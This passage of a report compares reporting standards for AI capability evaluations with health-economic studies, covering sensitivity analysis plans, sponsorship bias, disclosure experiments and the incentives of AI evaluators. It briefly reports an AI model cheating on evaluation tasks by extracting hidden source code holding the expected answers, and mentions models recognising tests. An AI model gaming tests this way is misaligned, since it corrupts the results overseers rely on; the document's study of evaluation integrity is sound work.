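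The time required is a more serious objection. METR runs each of its tasks six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. An outside evaluator with ten business days of access could hardly repeat that for every setting. Testing all combinations of the 12 inputs in the invented table, with two values each, would require 4,096 versions of the test.

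A one-way analysis of the same inputs would need only 12 versions besides the base case, and several of those would need no new runs. The evaluator can use saved answers to apply a stricter marking scheme, count refusals differently or leave out some questions. METR's March analysis recalculated results from existing data in this way. The evaluator can even partly examine the effect of token limits afterwards. METR took runs with a high limit and counted each one as a failure at any limit below the point where the AI model finished, which gave an estimated score for every lower limit. This takes almost no extra computation, but it is imperfect because a model may work differently when told it has few tokens.

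The evaluator can then use new runs to test the inputs most likely to change the conclusion, which in the example are tools and a higher token limit. They could start with one run per question, or 60 answers per setting, and add more if the score is close to the threshold. If even this is too expensive, the report should say which inputs the evaluator did not vary.

A developer could still run ten variations and publish only the four that stay below 60%. McCaslin and colleagues hope that a habit of reporting alternative conditions would discourage such cherry-picking, but readers cannot notice a missing result unless they know that the developer planned to produce it, so they need a dated plan of the variations.

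Health economists report their analysis plans under item 4 of CHEERS, and they have begun to agree on what a plan should contain. Husereau and colleagues cite a survey in which experts identified 58 essential items for plans that accompany randomised trials. Unlike item 4, STREAM's criterion 6.ii requires developers to state which results could have overturned their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

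STREAM gives an invented example of what a developer could register. Before testing, the developer tells the UK and US government institutes that it will raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the AI model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. An outsider could check the final rating against the five conditions.

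For the laboratory test, the plan might fix the base case, the range for each input and a rule against reporting the capability as absent if any set-up available to a novice scores 60% or more. Under that rule, the developer could not have published its conclusion, because adding the literature database alone raises the score to 63%.

A developer can still write favourable ranges into a plan, so reviewers should see it before testing starts. The plan also should not stop evaluators from correcting mistakes. In early 2026 METR discovered that a setting in its statistical software had been distorting its estimates. The correction, which no plan could have included, lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. McCaslin and colleagues accept changes in interpretation after registration if the developer acknowledges them, and the same rule would suit unplanned sensitivity analyses.

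### A draft item

An item for AI evaluations could combine the parts of CHEERS items 20 and 24 that deal with inputs and structure, and attach them to the plan in item 4:

Before testing, evaluators should write a dated plan that fixes the main settings, the alternatives they will examine and the results that would change their conclusion. They should state where readers can find the plan or which independent party holds it. For each score that supports a conclusion, they should vary each important input across its plausible range and report how much the score changes and how uncertain that change is. They should justify each range and list the inputs in order of effect. They should also vary the most influential inputs together and, where possible, give the value at which the conclusion would change. If they combine several uncertainties into one probability, they should state the distributions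 and any correlations they assumed. They should report results under other reasonable test formats or scoring methods, or explain why they tried none. They should list the structural assumptions they could not test, including the link between the score and real harm and any sign that the AI model identified the task as a test, and say which way each could move the conclusion. They should report every planned analysis, explain why they did not carry out any that are missing, and label those they added later.

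## Does it matter who pays for an evaluation, and does disclosure help?

A dated plan shows that evaluators chose their settings before they saw the results, but not whether the organisation paying for the work helped choose them or what it stood to gain. Health economists report this under items 27 and 28 of CHEERS, and have more than 20 years of research on how sponsored studies differ from others.

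### Items 27 and 28 in practice

Item 27 covers the funder's financial and other support and its role in the study. Husereau and colleagues also want authors to describe the funder's links to anyone else with an interest in the work, and to say so if they received no support.

For the invented drug, a full statement might say that the manufacturer paid a university team, gave it the trial data, suggested that the benefit lasts five years, and could comment on the draft but not stop publication. If the statement only named the manufacturer, the insurer would not learn that the five-year figure, on which its decision depends, was the manufacturer's suggestion.

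Item 28 covers authors' conflicts of interest. Husereau and colleagues illustrate both items with the same study. The UK's National Institute for Health Research, a public body, supported the work, and a steering committee supervised it independently. But one author had also received research money from one diagnostics company and consultancy fees from another, which a reader of the funding statement alone would not know. They warn that authors may otherwise not disclose such interests, because they are unaware of their own bias or believe that several conflicts cancel out.

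### How sponsored studies differ

The largest comparison is *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022). It covers 8,192 studies from a Tufts University registry, published between 1976 and 2021, that reported a cost per QALY clearly enough to analyse. Makers of drugs, medical devices or biotechnology funded all or part of 2,437 of them (29.7%). For each study, Xie and Zhou used the first ICER listed in the registry, usually the base case.

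In the sponsored studies, 78.1% of ICERs were below $50,000, compared with 65.4% in the others, or odds of about 3.6 to 1 against 1.9 to 1. After adjusting for differences such as disease, region and study design, Xie and Zhou found that the odds of an ICER below $50,000 were 2.06 times as high in sponsored studies. The ratio was 2.95 for a threshold of $100,000 and 3.34 for $150,000. In sponsored studies, only 7.3% of ICERs indicated very poor value (above $150,000, or a treatment that was both worse and more expensive), compared with 19.2% in other studies.

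Xie and Zhou also compared ICERs in the 5,877 studies where the treatment worked better and cost more. ICERs from sponsored studies were 33% lower, with a 95% interval of 26% to 40%. If the $40,000 for the invented drug came from a sponsored study, the unsponsored figure would be about $60,000 with a difference of that size, and the insurer would refuse to pay. But 33% is an average over thousands of treatments, so it isn't a suitable correction for a single study.

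The difference was much clearer in some types of study than in others.

| Type of study | Number of studies | Odds of an ICER under $50,000, sponsored relative to other (95% interval) | Size of sponsored ICERs relative to other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,192 | 2.06 (1.82 to 2.33) | 33% lower |
| Based on an economic model | 7,332 | 2.16 (1.90 to 2.46) | 35% lower |
| Based on a trial | 860 | 1.12 (0.74 to 1.68) | No significant difference |
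| Quality score above 5 | 2,528 | 2.04 (1.64 to 2.52) | 38% lower |
| Quality score above 3, up to 5 | 4,827 | 2.29 (1.95 to 2.68) | 35% lower |
| Quality score of 3 or less | 837 | 0.87 (0.56 to 1.35) | No significant difference |

Some analysts take their costs and outcomes from the patients in a single trial, and Xie and Zhou say trial registration has made this research better and more transparent. Analysts who build an economic model gather inputs from many sources and project them into the future. Xie and Zhou cite earlier research which found that sponsored studies tended to use inputs that favoured the sponsor's product. For the invented drug, the ICER could be anywhere from $25,000 to $100,000 depending only on how long the benefit is assumed to last.

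This explanation is plausible, but Xie and Zhou did not compare registered trials with unregistered ones, so they cannot separate the effect of registration from the effect of having fewer inputs to choose. There were also few trial-based studies, and their odds ratio at the $150,000 threshold was 1.60, with an interval of 0.93 to 2.75, so sponsorship could have a moderate effect on them too.

The quality scores suggest that a checklist will not solve the problem. The registry rates each study's methods and reporting from 0 to 7, and sponsored studies scored above 5 more often than others (36% against 29%). Among studies that scored above 5, sponsored ICERs were still 38% lower. Good reporting in general did not remove the difference, although the score also covers methods and does not measure how fully authors described the funder's role.

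Smaller reviews found something similar. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* (Hartmann, Knoth and colleagues, 2003) examined 150 studies of cancer care. Sponsorship was related to the studies' conclusions about costs, but not to whether they included a sensitivity analysis (48% of all the studies had none). Readers therefore could not have used a missing sensitivity analysis to identify the sponsored studies.

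### Could something else explain the difference?

A company that doubts its product is good value may never pay for a study of it. The products that companies do pay to study would then be better value, and their lower ICERs would be accurate. Xie and Zhou can't rule this out, because they did not match sponsored and unsponsored studies of the same treatment.

Studies of rival products are a better test of whether the sponsor affects the result. *Appropriateness of strategy comparisons in cost-effectiveness analyses of infant pneumococcal vaccination* (Scheffer, Coffeng and O'Mahony, 2023) reviewed 29 studies of vaccines against a bacterial infection that can cause pneumonia and meningitis. Pfizer and GSK make competing versions. All 11 studies sponsored by Pfizer favoured Pfizer's vaccine, and nine of the ten sponsored by GSK favoured GSK's. Among each company's studies that compared the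 two vaccines, most found the sponsor's both cheaper and more effective. Both sets of findings can be right only if the better vaccine varies by country. It may vary to some extent, since the studies covered 20 countries, but that is unlikely to produce such a neat split.

Studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, show the same pattern. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* (Catalá-López, Sanfélix-Gimeno and colleagues, 2013) reports that every company-sponsored study found that the sponsor's statin was good value, including against competing statins.

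*Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* (John-Baptiste and Bell, 2010) describes two further comparisons. In a review of single-drug studies from 2004 to 2009, about 95% of the 138 sponsored analyses had favourable results, compared with 50% of the rest. At NICE, which assesses treatments for the UK's health service, manufacturers submitted significantly lower ICERs than academic assessors calculated. The NICE result is harder to attribute to companies studying only their best products, because the assessors examine the products that manufacturers submit.

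Companies may also leave unfavourable results unpublished. About 70% of the ICERs in the registry were below $50,000 and about 20% were above $100,000, which Xie and Zhou interpret as a sign of publication bias. They add that the true sponsorship bias could be worse than they measured, but that depends on whether the term includes selective publication. If companies withheld their worst results, publishing them would raise the average sponsored ICER and narrow the gap, so part of the gap would come from publication decisions rather than from the analysis. Either source of bias misleads an insurer that relies on published studies. Item 27 can't help with unpublished studies, but a public register of planned studies could.

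Sponsored studies may compare the new treatment with different alternatives, too. Suppose that a cheap older drug for the invented disease costs $4,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 0.3 QALY. The new drug costs $20,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 0.5 QALY. A study that leaves out the older drug reports $40,000 per QALY. A study that includes it has to ask what the new drug adds to the next best option:

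ICER = ($20,000 − $4,000) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3) = $80,000 per QALY

Every figure in the first study is correct, but the insurer would still make the wrong decision. Xie and Zhou could not check whether comparators were appropriate, because the registry has no information on this. Scheffer and colleagues were able to check, and found that 16 of 22 sponsored vaccine studies left out the option of no vaccination, compared with one of seven independent studies. They considered that omission justified because earlier research had shown the vaccines to be worth their cost. But 21 of the 29 studies left out some other relevant option without good reason, and sponsored and independent studies did not differ significantly in this respect.

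When a sponsor influences the choice of comparator, that choice is one way sponsorship affects results, so it is not evidence against sponsorship bias. Product selection probably explains some of the 33%, but it cannot easily explain opposite findings about the same two vaccines.

Langley (2022), in *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, rejects the whole method. Langley argues that quality-of-life scores only rank health states, without measuring the distance between them. If so, multiplying a score by a number of years is meaningless, and so are the QALY, the ICER and any measure of bias based on ICERs. Langley also argues that past evidence cannot justify any assumption about the future, so analysts can defend almost any assumption, and CHEERS merely helps companies present results they have constructed to suit themselves. Langley would accept only claims that concern a single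 outcome and can be tested within a short time.

The second argument is overstated. Longer follow-up can show that a five-year benefit was a bad guess, and evidence on similar drugs can make some durations more likely than others. But Langley is right that transparency alone won't stop an analyst who is determined to reach a particular figure, and the results for high-scoring studies are consistent with that.

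### What readers do with a disclosure

Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost all types of conflict-of-interest policy, from accounting to finance, include it. Disclosure can protect readers only if they notice it, know roughly how much to discount the findings, and then do so.

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues tested whether doctors discount sponsored research. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the researchers gave 269 specialists in internal medicine abstracts of three invented trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied each trial's rigour, through features such as sample size, blinding and length of follow-up, and they also varied the funding disclosure.

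The doctors recognised better methods and had more confidence in them. But when a drug company had paid for the trial, they rated it as less rigorous and were less willing to act on it, whatever its quality. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to a summary by NEJM.

According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this worried the researchers, who thought that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour and that doctors might ignore large, well-designed trials because of who paid for them. Some scepticism seems reasonable, since the sponsorship gap in economic evaluations persisted among studies with high quality scores. But a reader who discounted every sponsored study equally would treat trial-based evaluations, where Xie and Zhou found no significant gap, as harshly as model-based ones.

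The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding, so they may have given the answer they thought was expected. Later experiments found less of an effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such reporting had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read an abstract about a fictitious antipsychotic drug, and disclosing industry funding made no difference to how reliable or relevant they considered the results. Psychiatrists who saw company sales representatives or received company money found the trial more credible than their colleagues did.

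The best evidence comes from an experiment in real peer review at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which ran from 2014 to 2018 with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*). For each manuscript, some reviewers received the authors' conflict of interest statements and others did not, so the researchers could compare scores for the same paper.

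Reviewers who saw the conflict-of-interest statements gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who did not gave 2.70. The confidence interval for the difference was −0.05 to 0.14. Editors had previously said they would need a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper, so the experiment rules out an average effect of that size. Reviewers who knew about a declared conflict scored the paper slightly higher than those who did not (2.96 against 2.85), though this could be chance.

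In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the information remembered seeing it. They thought conflicts of interest were important and strongly believed they could correct for them. Yet when John and colleagues asked what score they would have given in the other group, their answers were almost identical to their actual scores.

Disclosure may have had little effect because most of the declared conflicts were not very alarming. Of the 525 manuscripts with a conflict, only 115 reported money from a company, and many of the others reported government or non-profit grants. But scores were also nearly the same for those 115 (2.88 with disclosure and 2.85 without). John and colleagues suggest another reason: nobody tells reviewers what to do about a conflict. Reviewers could recommend rejection, check the methods more closely or consult another expert, and there is no agreement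 on which they should do. The experiment covered a single journal, and the researchers did not analyse the text of the reviews, although 81% of the reviewers they asked said the disclosure had not affected what they wrote.

### How disclosure affects the person who discloses

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which disclosure made advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators and showed them six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the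 estimator guessed high.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Difference from the true average of $18.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $1.68 too low |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $2.00 too high |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $6.00 too high |

Disclosure therefore added $4 to the average suggestion. Estimators would have had to subtract another $4 from the advice to be no worse off, but Cain and colleagues found that people generally do not discount biased advice enough. In their account, advisers exaggerate more after disclosing because they expect listeners to discount the advice, and they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

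Even a blunt warning that a source is biased may not stop it from influencing people. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

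Unlike students guessing the value of coins, health economists have to publish their inputs, reviewers may question them, and an obvious exaggeration could damage their reputation. Other laboratory studies suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harmful effects of disclosure. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. An economist who has worked with a company for years may sincerely believe that its drug's effect lasts five years, in which case a reader looking for signs of dishonesty will find none.

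### Disclosures that other people can use

Disclosure has benefits even if individual readers do not adjust their opinions. Xie and Zhou could measure the 33% gap only because thousands of authors had named their funders. They had to count studies that did not state their funding as unsponsored, so the true gap is probably larger if companies secretly paid for some of them. John and colleagues add that editors may use disclosures to select papers for closer scrutiny, and that researchers may avoid relationships they would have to disclose.

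A more specific disclosure could also solve part of the reviewers' problem. Readers of the drug study who learn only that the manufacturer paid have a reason to doubt the $40,000 result, but they can't tell how far off it might be. If they also learn that the manufacturer suggested assuming the benefit lasts five years, they can recalculate the result with a shorter period. The AI evaluation table has a column for who chose each input for the same reason.

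None of these experiments tested a disclosure that detailed, so its advantage is still a hypothesis. To use such a disclosure, readers would also need the economic model, or enough of it to recalculate the result. BMJ's *Systematic bias found in cost-effectiveness studies sponsored by industry* describes an editorial in which Adam Raymakers and Aaron Kesselheim, who led the 2012 experiment with doctors, call for open-source economic models. They also want more money for independent analyses, because even a complete disclosure leaves the sponsor's study as the only one available.

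## How do AI evaluators' incentives differ from those of trial sponsors?

A drug company that sponsors a study usually wants it to show that its product works and is worth the price. Researchers could measure sponsorship bias because they knew which direction to expect it in. AI developers want different results from different tests, and outside evaluators often depend on developers for things other than fees. If AI evaluators copied item 27 and disclosed only their funding, readers would miss much of what could have influenced the result.

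| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who controls access | Who pays | Who may review or block publication | Which result helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored drug trial | Sponsor, often with academic investigators | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor, if the contract allows it | The drug works and is good value |
| Developer tests its own AI model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | High scores on useful skills, low scores on dangerous ones |
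| Developer pays an evaluator | Evaluator, or both together | Developer | Developer | Developer, at least for confidential information | One that keeps the client |
| Donors fund an evaluator | Evaluator | Developer | Donors, though the developer may give free computing | Developer, on terms that vary | Reassuring ones may protect access, alarming ones may attract grants |
| Government institute | Institute | Developer, often voluntarily | Taxpayers | The government, and the developer for confidential information | Depends on the government's policy |

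The developer controls access in all four AI arrangements. Once a drug is on sale, an academic who is in a dispute with the manufacturer can still study patients who take it. An evaluator can likewise buy access to a released AI model, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or records of how its staff use the model.

### Which way would the bias run?

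A developer that sells a coding assistant wants its AI model to score high on software tasks. For a test of breaking into computer networks, a low score is more convenient because the company can then release the model with fewer restrictions. The two tests may draw on much the same skills.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. A company would prefer to advertise the 270-hour figure but give a regulator the 11.3-hour one. METR published all three figures and did not consider any of them robust.

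Chance variation also lets a developer shift the reported score. In the invented laboratory test, the score on the same 60 questions varies between sets of five runs, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. Suppose the evaluators try five equally good prompts. On average, the highest of the five scores will be 1.16 standard errors above the true score, and the lowest will be 1.16 below it. The AI model's true score on these questions is 54%, so the developer could expect to report about 56.7% by publishing the highest score or 51.3% by publishing the lowest.

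Weak elicitation is an even easier way to get a reassuring result. A drug sponsor that wants a lower ICER has to find an assumption that produces one and defend it to reviewers, while an evaluator who wants a low score on a dangerous skill only has to stop early. In the laboratory test, somebody had to set up a literature database to raise the score from 54% to 63%, and readers would not have noticed its absence. A team can also stop early without intending to mislead, since it may run out of time if the release date is two weeks away.

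The developer's preferred answer is sometimes unclear. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report that covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A figure below two is more reassuring, but a high figure would support Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that AI is increasingly building its own successors and the industry should slow down. A high figure might also impress investors.

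### Developers that test their own AI models

The weakness of self-testing is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said in a Stanford workshop keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Companies also often decide whether anyone else checks the results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate".

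Developers also have good reasons to want accurate results. They know their AI models better than any outsider, and a dangerous release could ruin them. If Brinsa's account is right, Anthropic's staff were franker in private than in public, so the problem was more in the wording than in the analysis. An outside reader with access to both versions can catch this, much as NICE's academic assessors recalculate a manufacturer's ICER. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's AI models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

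### Evaluators that developers pay

The best-documented dispute about payment concerns OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems for which it was to receive only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's AI models on the set and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

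Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only in time for the announcement of its o3 model, which set a record on the test. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a partner without explaining who owned the problems or who could see them.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know any of this. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and it later admitted that it should have done so systematically. In a reply in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

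There is no evidence here that OpenAI broke that promise, but the 50 held-out problems are a weak check on it. If an AI model scored around 50% on both those problems and the other 250, the difference between the two scores would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Training on the solutions could therefore raise the score on the 250 by ten points without producing a clear gap.

Readers would have learned about the funding, ownership and access from a full statement under item 27. But no reporting item can help an evaluator that has already signed a contract forbidding the disclosure. Epoch AI has since accepted another commission from OpenAI, for harder problems, and promised that in future it will disclose sponsorship and data access from the outset.

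Other evaluators, such as SecureBio, publish their terms. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for others, and it states which in every public report. It controls the methods and the write-up. Developers see its reports before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. It applied these terms when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. They are stricter than FrontierMath's, although a developer might still argue that an unwelcome detail is a trade secret.

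Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, generally asks for payment at market rates. It argues that evaluators should be able to earn a fair living, as in larger, more established industries. Like SecureBio, it refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's result.

An evaluator paid a fixed fee still has a reason to please the client. Suppose a developer renews a $200,000 contract 90% of the time after a reassuring report and 60% of the time after an alarming one. An alarming report then costs the evaluator an expected $60,000, even though the contract does not link payment to the findings. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs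 of fraud.

### Evaluators that live on donations

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But it uses a significant amount of free computing from developers. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

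METR is much less dependent on developers for money than a paid evaluator is, but it still needs them to give it access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about the consequences. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It explained that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, though it stood by its conclusions.

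The companies had no right to approve that report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement. But in June, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Because the terms can differ this much between two projects by the same evaluator in the same year, each report needs to state its own terms, even if the evaluator has a general policy on its website.

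An evaluator who might want a much better-paid job at a developer next year has something to lose, even if their employer takes no money from that developer. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that the organisation competes with AI companies for talent and is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

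Donors could push evaluators in the opposite direction. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that much of the field has grown with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has devoted many of them to preventing AI catastrophes. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators over these ties. If donors give because they fear catastrophe, an evaluator that keeps finding nothing to worry about may struggle to raise money.

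The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on access. METR's *Why donate?* advertises the Frontier Risk Report, but it also advertises a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, which is not an alarming result about AI's power. Nobody has compared the findings of evaluators with different donors, as Xie and Zhou did for drug sponsors. There is also no reason to assume that pressures from donors and developers cancel out. An evaluator might choose alarming topics to interest donors and soften individual findings to keep a developer's goodwill.

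### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need fees or donations, and its staff can often handle classified information that a nonprofit could not. But it may still have to accept the developer's timetable. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute also helps fund METR, so the funding arrangements sometimes overlap.

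Governments have their own reasons to prefer some results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now describes shared methods as a way to "build trust and support confident adoption" of AI. A government that wants businesses to adopt AI may welcome reassuring results, whereas one seeking new powers over developers may welcome worrying ones, and an institute's budget can depend on either kind of result.

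The institute should therefore report who set its priorities, what the developer's agreement allowed, and whether a minister or another agency could stop publication. Staufer and colleagues found nothing about integrity in the institutes' reports they scored. Public funding may remove the need to ask who paid the evaluators, but most of the other questions still need answers.

### What AEF-1 covers

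Evaluators have started to write common rules. Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* lists the Forum's first standard, AEF-1, under December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, groups its own commitments under five headings taken from AEF-1: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods, and sensitive information.

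Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes several of its clauses and finds gaps in them. One requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It does not expressly rule out control by a competitor, although evaluators must disclose a competitor's shareholding. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, an AI research company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor, meaning one that works inside OpenAI. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a rival's investment would still interest readers of Goodfire's findings. In American guidelines on heart disease, a panellist with a comparable tie can join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

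The question on employment covers only staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses people who have just left or have a job offer. Academic journals also require disclosure of past ties, going back 36 months under the rules that CHEERS uses and 48 months at *PNAS*. Bak-Coleman names a METR employee who worked on the Frontier Risk Report and had recently left OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the OpenAI job.

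Some of this criticism is too harsh. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would report a job offer under it. METR disclosed in one assessment that an evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, even though the answer to the employment question was "No". But a checklist is meant to prompt people who might otherwise forget or prefer not to say, so a specific question would be better.

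Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard cannot deal with future access, and that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Donors' stakes are fairly easy to add to a form. Future access is harder to cover, because nearly every evaluator hopes to work with the developer again. Evaluators could at least list their previous projects with the developer and any they are negotiating.

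The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, sets stricter terms for embedded evaluators. They must keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with frontier AI companies, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Frontier AI companies may not own or govern them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts a similar principle, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. These conditions would have prevented Arthur Andersen's consulting contracts, but they do little about the weaker pressures that METR described, which arose without ownership, fees or any reward for a particular finding.

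### Would more access help?

AEF-1 also calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues think this is too vague, so they propose three levels that evaluators and developers could use to describe the access an evaluator received.

| Level | Access to the AI model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends questions and sees the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or an AI model with low risk |
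| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator can also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine all the internals and train the AI model further | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

They link each level to a standard of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous capability. Deeper access would therefore directly address weak elicitation.

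The label "AL1" combines black-box access with minimal information, which need not go together. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could question the AI model, read its raw reasoning and use a version without the usual safeguards, all of which count as black-box access. But OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about internal matters, which is more than minimal information. The time evaluators get also varies, from none before release to more than 20 business days. A report that gives only "AL1" would hide these differences, so evaluators should describe access, information and time separately.

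Developers worry about security and staff time. Someone who can retrain an AI model and inspect its safeguards learns how to defeat them, and an evaluator that works for several companies could carry one company's methods to another. In 2026, the evaluator METR reported that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage such risks with confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and secure interfaces, as other industries do, but these measures take staff time.

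Deeper access can also make an evaluator more dependent on the developer, because the evaluator has more to lose if the developer withdraws that access. The evaluator still has to use the access well to produce evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes the two in its title, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

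### Would a different payer help?

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that selects and pays the assessors, so that no company hires its own. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, a company that invests $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that invests $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors who work with only one company would have to rotate after a set period.

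This would largely solve the problem of the $200,000 contract, since the developer could no longer reward a friendly evaluator with a renewal. An evaluator would still want to please the fund, so its incentives would depend heavily on who ran the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own group, could convene the founders and provide the first money. They also want outside groups to help govern it. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked the findings could stop paying.

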